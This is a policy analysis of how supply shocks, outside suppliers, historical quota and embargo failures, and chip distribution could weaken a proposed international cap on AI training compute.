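The later evidence mostly supports the calmer view. Spot prices for helium, which apply to immediate delivery, had doubled by late March and tripled by October, but spot sales normally account for only about 2% of the market, and most buyers have long-term contracts. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reported that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, had announced an average price increase of more than 30% for July, which may be a better guide to what ordinary customers pay. Chipmakers can afford this increase more easily than many other buyers because helium is a small part of the cost of a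 chip.

They also found another supplier quickly. American helium exports have risen 70% since the war began, according to CBS News. Wang (2026) reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that by July the United States had become the leading source for the three big East Asian chip economies. The American share of Taiwan's purchases of helium and similar gases rose from under 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese report *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單* (聯合新聞網).

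No published figure isolates the effect on chip output, but it seems to have been small. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted an academic in November who had heard of no plant shutting down, and SK Hynix saw "almost no chance" of being affected. However, one American chipmaker's supplier was restricting deliveries. South Korea's chip exports reached a record $62.98 billion in November, 264.9% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026).

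However, export value is a poor measure of output. The Korean report *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026) attributes part of the rise to higher memory prices, as demand from AI data centres outran supply. Chip exports were worth about 3.6 times as much as a year earlier, but if the average price had risen by the same factor, South Korea would have shipped no more chips than before. The record export value makes a large fall in output very unlikely, but helium supply problems could still have reduced production somewhat.

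By switching to US helium, Asian chipmakers have replaced one dependence with another, according to Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. The United States produced about 43% of the world's helium in 2025, most of it at a single site in Wyoming, and it can't cover the shortage indefinitely. Some suppliers are already drawing on reserves in underground salt caverns. In October the US government added helium to its list of critical materials because it is used in chipmaking, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. The shift to US helium moves leverage over a compute agreement away from third-party states and towards one of the two powers that would lead it.

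### Fuel for Taiwan and South Korea

Electricity is harder to do without than helium. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) supplied over 47% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and Qatar supplied 33.7% of the LNG, according to Infobae's *Taiwán asegura que su suministro de gas natural está "garantizado" hasta septiembre* (2026). LNG has to stay at about −162°C and slowly boils away, so large stocks are expensive. Taiwan requires a safety stock of only 11 days.

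Taiwan's eleven days of gas reserves were enough because it lost only a third of its supply. With other suppliers still delivering, the reserves could cover the shortfall for about 33 days, far longer than Taiwan needed to find replacements. On 3 March the government planned to redirect cargoes from countries such as Australia and the United States, then swap deliveries with Japan and South Korea, and finally buy on the spot market (Liu and Lee, 2026, *Gas supply secure through March, minister says amid rationing fears*). Six days later it had secured 20 of the 22 cargoes it needed for March and April (Tseng and Ko, 2026, *Taiwan's natural gas supply sufficient through April, minister says*).

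Other exporters had good reason to supply Taiwan because it could pay. In April, Taiwan's economy minister said that a major gas-producing country had offered to meet all of the island's needs, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it has assurances over LNG supplies from 'major' country*. By 8 May, his ministry had reported no shortage of electricity or oil since the war began. The government had an interest in sounding confident, but it could hardly have hidden power cuts at TSMC.

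Avoiding a shortage was expensive. In September Taiwan proposed a supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion (US$19.8 billion), nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. Its state oil company will also invest up to US$4.4 billion in an Alaskan gas project and buy 6 million tonnes of LNG a year once production begins, according to Focus Taiwan's *CPC to invest up to US$4.4 billion in Alaska LNG project* (2026). Those 6 million tonnes equal roughly a quarter of Taiwan's current annual LNG imports.

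Before the war, South Korea got about 70% of its crude oil from the Middle East. Oil is easy to store, and as a member of the International Energy Agency, South Korea must hold enough to cover at least 90 days of net imports. Its required gas reserve covers only about nine days, but nuclear reactors supply nearly a third of its electricity, while Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025. South Korea depended more heavily on the region for bromine, another chipmaking material, with 90% of its bromine imports coming from Israel, which was also at war.

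A blockade of Taiwan would be far worse than the closure of Hormuz. If all deliveries stopped, Taiwan's gas stock would last only 11 days. No third-party state could do anything comparable. China is probably the only country that would both want such a blockade and have the navy for it, and it would be a leader of the proposed cap.

### Why finished chips are harder to stop

A typical server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, or perhaps 170 with its packaging. Ten thousand H100s in packaged servers would weigh a little over 200 tonnes, which two or three large cargo aircraft could carry. At 2025 prices, the chips alone would be worth about $310 million. A single LNG tanker carries some 70,000 tonnes of gas, which is far too much to move by air and is usually worth much less than the chips.

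Air routes are also easier to change. Many Western and Japanese airlines have flown around Russia since 2022, and the extra time and fuel this takes would hardly matter for cargo worth over a million dollars a tonne. Aircraft flying from Taiwan to the United States can cross the Pacific without entering any hostile country's airspace. A third-party state can refuse landing rights or search cargo at its own airports, but it does not control a chokepoint for most chip shipments comparable to Hormuz.

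Transporting chips by air makes it hard to cut off supplies to a compute agreement's members in transit. It also makes illicit shipments easy to move, because smugglers can use the same aircraft and members have far less time to intercept the cargo than they would with a ship.

### Stopping production does not break a cap

A blockade that stops chip production does not make a non-party more able to break a training cap. Suppose the cap's members hold nine million H100-equivalents, a non-party holds 20,000, and the world's factories add three million a year, all for members. If a blockade stops the factories for a year, the members will have nine million chips at the end of it instead of twelve million. The non-party will still have its 20,000, which could already exceed the proposed training limit within about 28 hours, but the halt in production would make it harder to buy more.

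A halt might even help an agreement whose members wanted fewer new chips to track. But it would delay any plan to replace older chips with new ones that inspectors could monitor remotely. Scarcer chips would also fetch higher prices, so smugglers would have more to gain from diverting them.

The greater danger to a cap is political, because a disruption can put members at a disadvantage. In April, Iran was already describing the strait as open to ships from non-hostile states that followed its rules. A state beside a shipping route could similarly let non-members' cargoes through and stop those of members. It would need to know who was buying each cargo, which traders could disguise, but stopping even some of the members' cargoes would give importing states a reason to leave.

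Shortages also cost some countries more than others. Taiwan is paying billions for emergency energy support while American companies sell it more helium and gas. If a country outside the agreement caused a similar shortage to protest a compute cap, Taiwan and South Korea might want to settle well before the United States did. The members would then have to decide whether to share the losses or loosen the limits.

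Iran's experience suggests that concessions are possible but hard to keep. According to The Maritime Executive, Iran made its April announcement after the United States helped press Israel to pause its attacks on the Lebanese group Hezbollah for ten days. The June agreement ended an American blockade of Iranian ports, but the United States reimposed it in July. Iran now wants an end to the war on all fronts, the return of its frozen assets, and relief from oil sanctions and the blockade, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tankers struck in Hormuz as Iran hold talks with Qatar*. After nine months it has none of these. Trump says Iran's terms are unacceptable, according to The Times of Israel's *Hormuz tankers hit in apparent Iranian attacks as Qataris visit Tehran*.

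The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has become the central bargaining chip in talks between the United States and Iran, according to the Reuters report *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (MarineLink, 2026), but the American blockade is severely damaging Iran's economy. Iran accepts that loss in a war over its security, but a government that merely objected to a limit on AI training would have much less reason to accept a similar one.

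A state that disrupted energy supplies or shipping over a compute cap would also make enemies of countries that had done nothing to it. Qatar has been mediating between Iran and the United States, yet it lost most of its gas exports and was hit by the strikes on Ras Laffan. Gulf exports of refined fuels are still at about half their pre-war level, and diesel in Europe costs roughly 77% more than before the war, according to Schuler. Inflicting such losses might persuade undecided governments to join the cap.

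### Power for data centres

Cutting off electricity affects existing chips, so its effect on a compute cap depends on whose chips they are. An outsider that cuts power to a monitored data centre in a member state reduces computing that the agreement already controls, while cutting power to an unmonitored cluster in a non-party helps the members enforce their limit.

The host state's government usually has the most control over a data centre's electricity supply. In January 2022, Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off cryptocurrency miners, whose warehouses of specialised computers resemble data centres, because the country was short of electricity. A government that wanted to enforce a compute cap could do the same to a company that refused inspection. A government that had stayed out of the agreement and was sponsoring the training itself would keep the power on, so member states would need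 another way to stop the training.

A host country's fuel sometimes comes from another country. Before the war, the United Arab Emirates, which hosts large data centres, got around a quarter of its gas from Qatar through an undersea pipeline. If the Emirates stayed outside a cap that Qatar had joined, the other members might ask Qatar to reduce the flow. Qatar would probably be reluctant, since it kept the gas flowing even when the Emirates and several neighbours cut trade and transport links with it in 2017. A large cut would affect homes and hospitals as well as data centres, and the Emirates could give its data centres priority.

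Even a complete cut in electricity and fuel supplies might come too late to stop a small run. Ten thousand H100s need about 15 megawatts, including servers and cooling, and would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 56 hours. Diesel generators could power that run with about 220,000 litres of fuel, or about seven road tankers. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would take more than seven months and a hundred times as much fuel. Cutting off electricity and fuel works much better against a long attempt to overtake the leading developers than against a run just above the proposed limit.

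## How outside suppliers weakened past quotas and embargoes

Outsiders can weaken an agreement without threatening anyone, by selling what its members have agreed to hold back or by giving the members' own companies someone else to trade with. A compute cap resembles a production quota, because members restrain themselves and hope that nobody else fills the gap. Denying chips to a state resembles an embargo, a ban on trade with a chosen target. Quotas and embargoes have often failed while outsiders were working against them, but members also cheat, quarrel and set terms they can't keep up, so judging the outsiders' effect requires separating it from these other causes.

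### The tin agreement

From 1956 to 1985, governments of tin-mining and tin-consuming countries tried to keep the price of tin within an agreed band under six successive International Tin Agreements. Their International Tin Council could set export quotas for the producing members. It also ran a buffer stock, whose manager bought tin when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. According to Rogers (1990), in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, the members early on produced about 90% of the world's mined tin.

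A quota that supports prices becomes harder to maintain as outside suppliers sell more. If buyers want *D* tonnes at the supported price and outsiders sell *S* tonnes, members can sell only *D − S* tonnes without pushing the price down. A high price reduces *D* because canmakers and other buyers switch to cheaper materials. After a few years, it also raises *S* because new mines open.

Tin rose from $3,700 a ton in 1972 to $16,700 in 1981–82, according to The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*. Brazil, which never joined the International Tin Agreement that supported the price, mined 6,645 tonnes in 1979. In the first months of 1985, up to November, it mined about 26,000 tonnes, second only to Malaysia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Producer Says Tin Prices Should Fall*. That was around 14% of annual world consumption. The supported price was probably not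 the only reason for this growth, since Brazil had the world's lowest mining costs and raised its output to 44,000 tonnes by 1988, well after the price had collapsed.

*Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory, 1990) reports that members cut their exports by almost 40% for three years to hold the price up. Brazil raised its own by more than half in 1984 alone, to 14,278 tonnes, which was over a tenth of world exports. But smugglers in Southeast Asia, where several of the main producing members were, put a similar amount on the market that year. The members' failure to police their own miners and traders may therefore have harmed the agreement about as much as Brazil, its largest outside competitor, did.

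Bolivia and the United States, both recent members, stayed out of the sixth tin agreement, which began in 1982. The United States was also selling tin from a military stockpile. Between 1962 and 1989 it sold 183,706 tonnes, about a year's world output.

The council's larger problem was that tin production exceeded demand. Rogers calculates a surplus of some 110,000 tonnes between 1978 and 1983, even though export controls were in force for part of that time. In 1981, during a severe recession, buyers used only 85% of the tin produced. The council nevertheless raised its price band late that year, and in 1982 it had to buy 51,665 tonnes for its buffer stock to defend the new floor.

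The manager increasingly borrowed to buy tin. Banks lent him 70–75% of the value of the tin he pledged as security, and he used the money to buy more tin, which he pledged too. Ignoring interest and fees, a manager who starts with £100 million of tin and borrows 75% each time can build a holding of £400 million (£100 million ÷ (1 − 0.75)), £300 million of it bought with debt. If the price then falls by a quarter, the tin is worth no more than the debt. The agreement limited the stock to 62,823 tonnes, but he got around this by having brokers hold tin in their own names. By October 1985 the council controlled about 79,000 tonnes and had promised to buy another 63,504.

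Exchange rates worsened the council's position. It set its prices in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the US dollar, but borrowed and traded mostly in pounds. As the dollar strengthened, the floor price rose from £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. When the pound recovered that spring, the tin that banks held as security lost value in sterling, and the banks asked for more security.

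Canada and other consuming members wanted a lower floor price, but Malaysia opposed the change and had enough votes to block it alone. Producers also asked Brazil to limit its exports or join the council, but Brazil did not want an international body to hold back its young industry. On 24 October 1985 the council ran out of money, with gross liabilities of £897 million. Tin, which had been trading at £8,330 a tonne the day before, fell to £6,000 within weeks and later below £4,000.

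Brazil made the tin quotas more painful for members, and producers resisted tighter ones partly because they expected outsiders to replace the tin they held back. But the council itself chose to raise the price in a recession and to borrow so heavily. Rogers cites two economists, Anderson and Gilbert, who suggest that the floor price might have held if the dollar had kept rising against the pound. With less debt, the agreement would probably have weakened gradually, and its members could have lowered the price or let the agreement expire. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that such agreements need realistic prices, which the members had not set, and control over a high proportion of output, which Brazil had reduced.

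Outside suppliers contributed more to the failure of the next attempt. In March 1987 the Association of Tin Producing Countries, which represented the main producers, brought back export quotas. Brazil and China did not join but cooperated at first, and over three years the world used about 45,000 tonnes more tin than it produced. Mines increased production after prices jumped in 1989. Brazil and China accounted for about 40% of world output that year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut*. Thoburn, in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, finds that sales from these two countries did much to make the association's quotas ineffective. The association had no buffer stock or comparable debts that could explain the failure.

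### Coffee and the buyers outside the agreement

Nearly all coffee-exporting countries belonged to the International Coffee Agreement, first signed in 1962, so the countries outside it were mostly buyers. Exporting members accepted quotas, and importing members, including the United States and most of Western Europe, agreed to keep out coffee sold above those quotas. The 1983 agreement had a target price range of $1.15 to $1.50 a pound, according to papers for a US Senate Finance Committee hearing on it. A World Bank study found that the quotas kept prices fairly stable for a time from October 1980, despite large swings in the harvest.

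The quotas did not apply to exports to non-members, which went mainly to the Soviet bloc and parts of the Middle East and Asia and made up perhaps 10–15% of all exports. A country that had harvested more than its quota could store the surplus or sell it to a non-member at a large discount, and many chose to sell. The agreement did not ban trade with non-members, whereas the Montreal Protocol later did for ozone-depleting chemicals.

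Some of the coffee sold cheaply to non-members was smuggled into member countries. If members paid $1.20 a pound and non-members paid 70 cents, a trader who bought at the lower price and used false papers to bring the beans into a member country could earn up to 50 cents a pound before costs. Importing members that obeyed the rules paid more than countries that had never joined. According to Global Coffee Report, Bernhard Rothfos, a major German trader, complained in July 1989 that these members also could not get enough of the high-quality arabica they wanted.

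Coffee exporters quarrelled over how to divide the quotas under the International Coffee Agreement. Brazil had dominated the early agreement, but *The World Coffee Market and the International Coffee Agreement* (Pieterse and Silvis, 1988) found that Brazil's declining share of production and stocks made decisions on quotas and prices harder. Central American countries and Mexico, which grew the milder coffee that American buyers increasingly preferred, wanted larger quotas. Brazil would not give up any of its share of the quotas, which was about 30%. Members failed to agree on new terms, and the quotas ended in July 1989.

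The average world coffee price fell from about $1.16 a pound in 1988 to 53 cents in 1992. Foli (2015), in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*, notes that this was the lowest level in twenty years. The quotas had probably been raising the price by less than this fall suggests, because exporters also sold off stocks that the quotas had made them hold.

The non-members contributed to the breakdown by giving exporters another place to sell and importers a reason to complain. But exporting members chose to sell to them at a discount, and the quarrel over shares would have continued even if every non-member had joined. The cap that Scher and colleagues propose would avoid part of this quarrel, because it sets the same limit on a training run everywhere rather than dividing a total among countries. A scheme of national chip allowances, like the abandoned American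 framework of January 2025, would have to revise its shares whenever one country's industry grew faster than another's.

### The oil that the League left out

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and in November the League of Nations responded with sanctions that about fifty states adopted. These states stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. According to Together We Learn's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*, they also banned sales of some raw materials but left out oil, steel, pig iron, copper and cotton, reasoning that Italy could get these from countries outside the League, notably the United States. The embargo was therefore weaker from the start because members expected outside suppliers to keep selling.

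The United States supplied only 6.6% of Italy's petroleum imports in 1934, according to a February 1936 newspaper report in Papers Past's *America and Oil Sanctions*. But it produced more than half of the world's oil, so if League members had cut off most of Italy's supply, it could quickly have sold Italy more. It shipped Italy 249,944 barrels in August 1935, more than four times as much as in August 1934, according to figures in Hansard's *Italy and Abyssinia*. This increase came before the sanctions and probably reflects Italian preparations for war, but it shows how fast an outside supplier with spare capacity can increase its sales.

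In February 1936 a League of Nations committee of experts reported that an oil embargo on Italy would take effect in three to three and a half months if the United States helped, according to a chronology on ibiblio, an online archive. The committee also considered banning the shipment of oil to Italy. According to a telegram from Gilbert, an American diplomat in Geneva, it expected that Italy's own tankers could meet about half of the country's needs and other countries' ships could bring the rest, with more difficulty and expense.

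American cooperation with a League oil embargo was uncertain. The Roosevelt administration had asked companies not to sell Italy more than normal amounts, but the law let it ban only arms exports. *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* models Italy's monthly demand for crude oil and concludes that the embargo's effect would have depended entirely on how the administration defined "normal peace-time supply". A definition based on 1934 sales would have left Italy very little American oil to replace what the League withheld, while one based on late 1935 would have allowed much more. The study also finds that Italy could have withstood an embargo on coal, which Germany, also outside the League by then, could supply.

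Britain and France had their own reasons to avoid an oil embargo. They feared it would lead to war with Italy, which they wanted on their side against Germany. In December 1935, League members put off a decision on oil while the British and French foreign ministers secretly drafted a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Britain also kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships, although it could have closed it without American help.

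The delay mattered because an oil embargo imposed on 12 February, the day of the experts' report, would have taken effect in mid-May at the earliest, after Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May. If the League had included oil in November and the same estimate had applied then, Italy would have run short by early March. The prospect of American sales was a real obstacle, but it also gave reluctant members a respectable reason to wait.

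### Rhodesia's neighbours and Britain's oil companies

Rhodesia, a British colony run by its white minority, declared independence without Britain's consent in November 1965. It had no known oil. A British minister later told parliament that losing outside supplies would gravely damage Rhodesia's economy and its ability to keep fighting, according to Hansard. Britain banned oil sales to Rhodesia on 17 December. The next month Prime Minister Harold Wilson told other Commonwealth leaders that the rebellion would be over in weeks rather than months, according to the Anti-Apartheid Movement, a British campaign group, but it lasted until December 1979.

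Britain closed Rhodesia's main oil supply route, a pipeline from the port of Beira in Mozambique, which Portugal then ruled. As foreign secretary, Owen (1978) told parliament in *1978 Statement on Rhodesia* that no oil had entered Beira after 17 December and that Rhodesia's only refinery had been shut since the end of that month. In April 1966 the UN Security Council authorised Britain to stop tankers bound for Beira.

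Traders switched to refined fuel and brought it into Rhodesia through South Africa and Lourenço Marques, Mozambique's other large port. Rhodesia was a small market, so its neighbours could supply it without much strain on their own imports. The Security Council made the oil embargo binding on all UN members in December 1966 and widened the sanctions in 1968, but South Africa and Portugal, both members, refused to comply. Britain could have tried to blockade Lourenço Marques, but the port also served South Africa, which Britain did not want to confront.

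British companies helped supply Rhodesia with oil even though Britain led the embargo. Under a swap arrangement that ran until 1971, the French company Total supplied Rhodesia, and Shell and BP repaid Total with oil in South Africa. The British companies could say that they were not delivering oil to Rhodesia themselves, although their oil replaced what Rhodesia used. According to Owen's later account, published by The Insider, the companies told the British government about the swap in 1968, and it took no steps to consider prosecution. Many other governments enforced the sanctions poorly. The United States openly breached them between 1971 and 1977 by allowing imports of Rhodesian chrome, which Congress had authorized.

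Events in 1976 suggest how much the embargo depended on Rhodesia's neighbours. Newly independent Mozambique closed its border with Rhodesia in March, which left South Africa in control of nearly all of Rhodesia's fuel supply. South Africa wanted a settlement and slowed deliveries of fuel and arms. By September the Rhodesian leader, Ian Smith, had accepted majority rule in principle. Guerrilla attacks and American diplomacy also put pressure on him, but a decade of UN resolutions had not been enough to bring him to that point. Britain had already shown South Africa that it would face little penalty for refusing to help with the embargo.

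### Early's work on sanctions-busting

*Busted Sanctions*, by the political scientist Bryan Early, examines over 60 years of US economic sanctions and concludes that third parties who support the target are the primary cause of failure. Some want the trade. Others give aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba, an example from the book's introduction. In "Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies" (Cato Unbound, 2014), Early writes that sanctions rarely succeed once the target gets significant help of this kind.

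Early had previously studied which states undermine sanctions. He built a measure of sanctions-busting for 77 cases between 1950 and 1990 and used it to compare two explanations. One was that security mattered most, so allies of the state imposing the sanctions would be less likely to undermine them. The other was that commerce mattered most, so companies would follow profits and their governments would let them. The commercial explanation fit the cases much better, and the imposing state's close allies were more likely than other states to trade with the target. An ally can often expect forgiveness because the imposing state needs its friendship for other purposes. In *Trading with Sanctioned States*, Early studied responses to the US sanctions on Iran and Cuba alongside the statistics.

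Early and Spice (2011), in *Unmasking the Black Knights*, found that the timing, scale and motive of a sanctions-buster's support all affect how much it damages the sanctions. Earlier studies that recorded only whether a target had outside help missed these differences.

These findings are weaker evidence of causation than the book's conclusion suggests. The course notes *Sanctions Enforcement* explain that a government that expects sanctions to hurt may give in to the threat, so hard cases are overrepresented among the sanctions that are imposed. Long sanctions also give traders more time to find new routes, so failure may partly cause sanctions-busting as well as result from it. Other researchers have modelled trade differently and reached different conclusions about which states become sanctions-busters. The cases also cover American sanctions, most of them against a single country, whereas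 a joint American and Chinese control would leave outsiders with fewer powerful protectors.

The finding about allies is still a useful warning for chip controls. A government under American protection that hosts large data centres may be a more likely source of leakage than a declared opponent, because it has better access to the chips and less fear of punishment.

### The naval limits that a member ended

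Outsiders had almost nothing to do with the failure of the naval limits between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These five powers owned nearly all of the world's modern battleships, and a new one took years to build, so no outsider could have overtaken them quickly or in secret.

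Japan came to resent its lower limit. In its note of December 1934, published by the U.S. Department of State, it said it wanted to end the system of ratios. It had asked the other powers to end the treaty jointly, but they had refused, so it gave notice alone. Under the treaty, one member's notice was enough to end the limits for all five, and they expired on 31 December 1936. U.S. Secretary of State Cordell Hull expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew, according to *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (1934).

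Japan also left talks on a replacement treaty in January 1936, after the other powers refused it equality. A Japanese spokesman said at the time that his country would not start a building race, according to Papers Past's *Naval Policy*. In November 1937, Japan began work on the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old treaty had allowed.

A compute cap led by the United States and China would face the same danger. If either country came to believe that the cap locked in the other's lead, it could leave, and it would have far more chips than any outsider. The remaining members would then have little reason to keep complying, even if the cap stayed legally in force.

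### How far the likeness to compute goes

The outsiders' share of supply turns out to be a poor guide to the damage they did.

| Case | Outside share of supply | Speed of outside expansion | Members' gain from cheating | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin, to 1985 | About 10% at first; Brazil alone near 14% of world use by 1985 | Brazil's output roughly quadrupled in six years | High for smugglers, who sold at a supported price | Price set too high and defended with debt |
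| Coffee, to 1989 | Almost none; the outsiders were buyers | Outside markets grew gradually | High for exporters with a surplus | Quarrels over quota shares, made worse by cheap outside sales |
| Italy, 1935–36 | United States: 6.6% of Italy's petroleum imports in 1934 | Months or less | Oil sales, and for Britain and France less risk of war | Members left out oil, partly because of the United States |
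| Rhodesia, from 1965 | Nearly all oil routes once Beira closed | Months | High for oil companies and chrome buyers | South African and Portuguese help, which Britain tolerated |
| Naval limits, to 1936 | Very small | Years | Large for Japan, which wanted equality | A member withdrew |

Chip production would be among the slowest entries in this table. Brazil needed good deposits and ordinary mining equipment, while a country making advanced chips would need machines, materials and skills that a few companies control. An outsider is more likely to get compute the way Rhodesia got oil, from companies in member states and through a cooperative neighbour. The danger therefore depends only partly on how fast outsiders can build factories, since ships or aircraft could bring in existing chips within weeks.

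A cap on training would also affect prices differently than the tin quotas did. The quotas raised the price of tin, which encouraged outsiders to mine more. A training cap would reduce demand for chips from the members' developers. If factories kept producing at the same rate, chips could become cheaper and outsiders could afford more of them. The proposed ban on selling chips to non-parties should prevent outsiders from getting that surplus, as long as members enforce it better than the Tin Council's members enforced their quotas.

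The tin agreement lasted 29 years, even though about a tenth of production was outside it from the start. It could last because the harm from outside tin was roughly proportional to the amount, so a small outside supplier lowered the price only a little. A compute cap leaves much less room for outside supply, since even ten thousand chips could break the proposed training limit within days. The harm would depend on what the resulting model could do, and the number of chips would be a poor measure of it.

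Members of a compute agreement might also get less warning than the Tin Council's members did. The council's managers could follow the pressure on the tin price every day, and they warned members months before the money ran out. A training run outside the agreement might go unnoticed until somebody used the model, and by then its owner could have sent copies of the weights to other countries. The informal halt to nuclear testing has survived six North Korean tests, but those tests did not give other countries a bomb the way copied weights could give them a model.

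## Chips and chip-making beyond the agreement's reach

A state outside a compute agreement needs chips to train anything the members have banned. It may already have them in data centres that companies built before the agreement began. It may get more through smugglers and resellers, or rent time on chips in another country. A few states could also try to make their own.

### Where the world's AI chips are

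Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If 18 per cent of them were still outside the United States and China, that was about 2.7 million. There must be more now, because Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Even if nearly every host country joined a cap and the holdouts had only 1 per cent of those 2.7 million, they would have 27,000, while the members would forbid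 anyone to keep more than 16 unmonitored.

The national shares are uncertain, especially China's. In an older Epoch AI count of large clusters, from May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity and China had 15%. That count covered only facilities that researchers could identify, so the difference between the two figures for China doesn't show that its share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the cluster data, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little information about Chinese computing is public.

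Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips are in other countries. If one of those countries stayed outside a cap, the United States could still give orders to the American owner, but the host government would control the site and could refuse to admit inspectors.

Inspectors would also have to find the sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a public map, based on satellite images and building permits, of 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Inspectors could visit that many without much trouble. The other 56% is at sites not yet on the map, many of them probably smaller. Chip sellers and intelligence agencies know about more of these sites than the public does.

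The Gulf states and South-East Asia share the remaining 18% with Europe, Japan, India and everyone else, so they now hold little compared with what they plan to build. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India and 2.5 in Brazil, and smaller ones in countries such as Malaysia. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January. At the same efficiency, the Emirati projects alone could run about seven million H100-equivalents. Much of the announced capacity may never be built, particularly if Trump stops American companies from building abroad or the Hormuz crisis keeps disrupting Gulf investment.

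### How long a banned run takes

An H100 often runs at less than half its rated peak. At 40% of peak, it performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29 days on 1,000 chips and about five years on 16. The proposed 16-chip limit therefore makes a run of this size impractical with today's methods.

Those methods are improving. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold every year, a developer would need only 1/27 as much after three years. Sixteen H100s could then do in about 67 days what would have taken them five years at the start.

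Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett, like Scher, works at MIRI. The table shows how long 16 H100s would need to match a model that initially took 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
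|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 603 days | 201 days | 67 days |
| 10-fold | 181 days | 18 days | 43 hours |
| 60-fold | 30 days | 12 hours | 12 minutes |

The bottom row is hardly a forecast, since a rate measured over a short period may not last for three years, and a developer outside the agreement would have to learn the new methods. Progress would probably also slow under a cap, because followers would have no newer models to copy.

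But even at the slowest rate in the table, a threefold reduction each year, the compute needed to match the results of today's 10^24 FLOP training run would fall below 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. The proposal has no controls below that level, so members would have to keep lowering their limits and inspecting smaller clusters. Barnett expects this kind of control to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

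Developers may also get better at dividing one training run among many small clusters in different places. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on this. Members could respond by allowing even fewer unmonitored chips, but they would then have to inspect many more owners.

### What a compute haven needs

Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply. In climate policy, economists measure it as a ratio. If a carbon tax cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes and factories abroad emit 20 tonnes more as a result, the leakage is 20%, and four-fifths of the benefit remains. A compute cap can have a very low leakage rate and still fail, because its members may be trying to prevent even one dangerous project.

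A compute haven is a host state that attracts data centres by staying outside the controls, much as a tax haven attracts profits with low taxes. Besides lenient laws and some office space, which can be enough for a tax haven, it needs imported chips and a great deal of electricity.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) modelled where companies choose to build data centres and found that how quickly they can get power matters most, ahead of energy costs and tax incentives. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to start a year sooner.

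A developer that could not train at home at all might accept much worse terms. It would still need a country that could supply power quickly, which excludes most small states that might want the business. Carnegie ranked the United States and the United Arab Emirates highest, so the Emirates would make an unusually effective haven if it stayed outside a cap. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so members would have limited warning of a new site.

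The Emirates has strong reasons not to become a haven while it depends on American chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going there, except when only certain preapproved companies are involved in the transaction. A government that wanted to run a haven would do better to install the chips before announcing its refusal.

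### Chinese subsidiaries and the rules that seemed to lapse

Malaysia came closer to being a haven in 2025, though it had not refused to join any agreement. Since November 2023, American rules had required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the buyer was in another country. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 moved this requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations. When the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, exporters had reason to wonder whether the requirement still applied to those chips. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could apparently buy the Nvidia Blackwell chips that its parent could not import into China.

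The department answered on 31 May 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which explained that the requirement was older than the framework and still applied. Reuters described the guidance as a move to close a potential loophole that the department had created. The legal disagreement matters to companies that sold chips without a licence, but the amount of leakage depends more on what those companies believed at the time.

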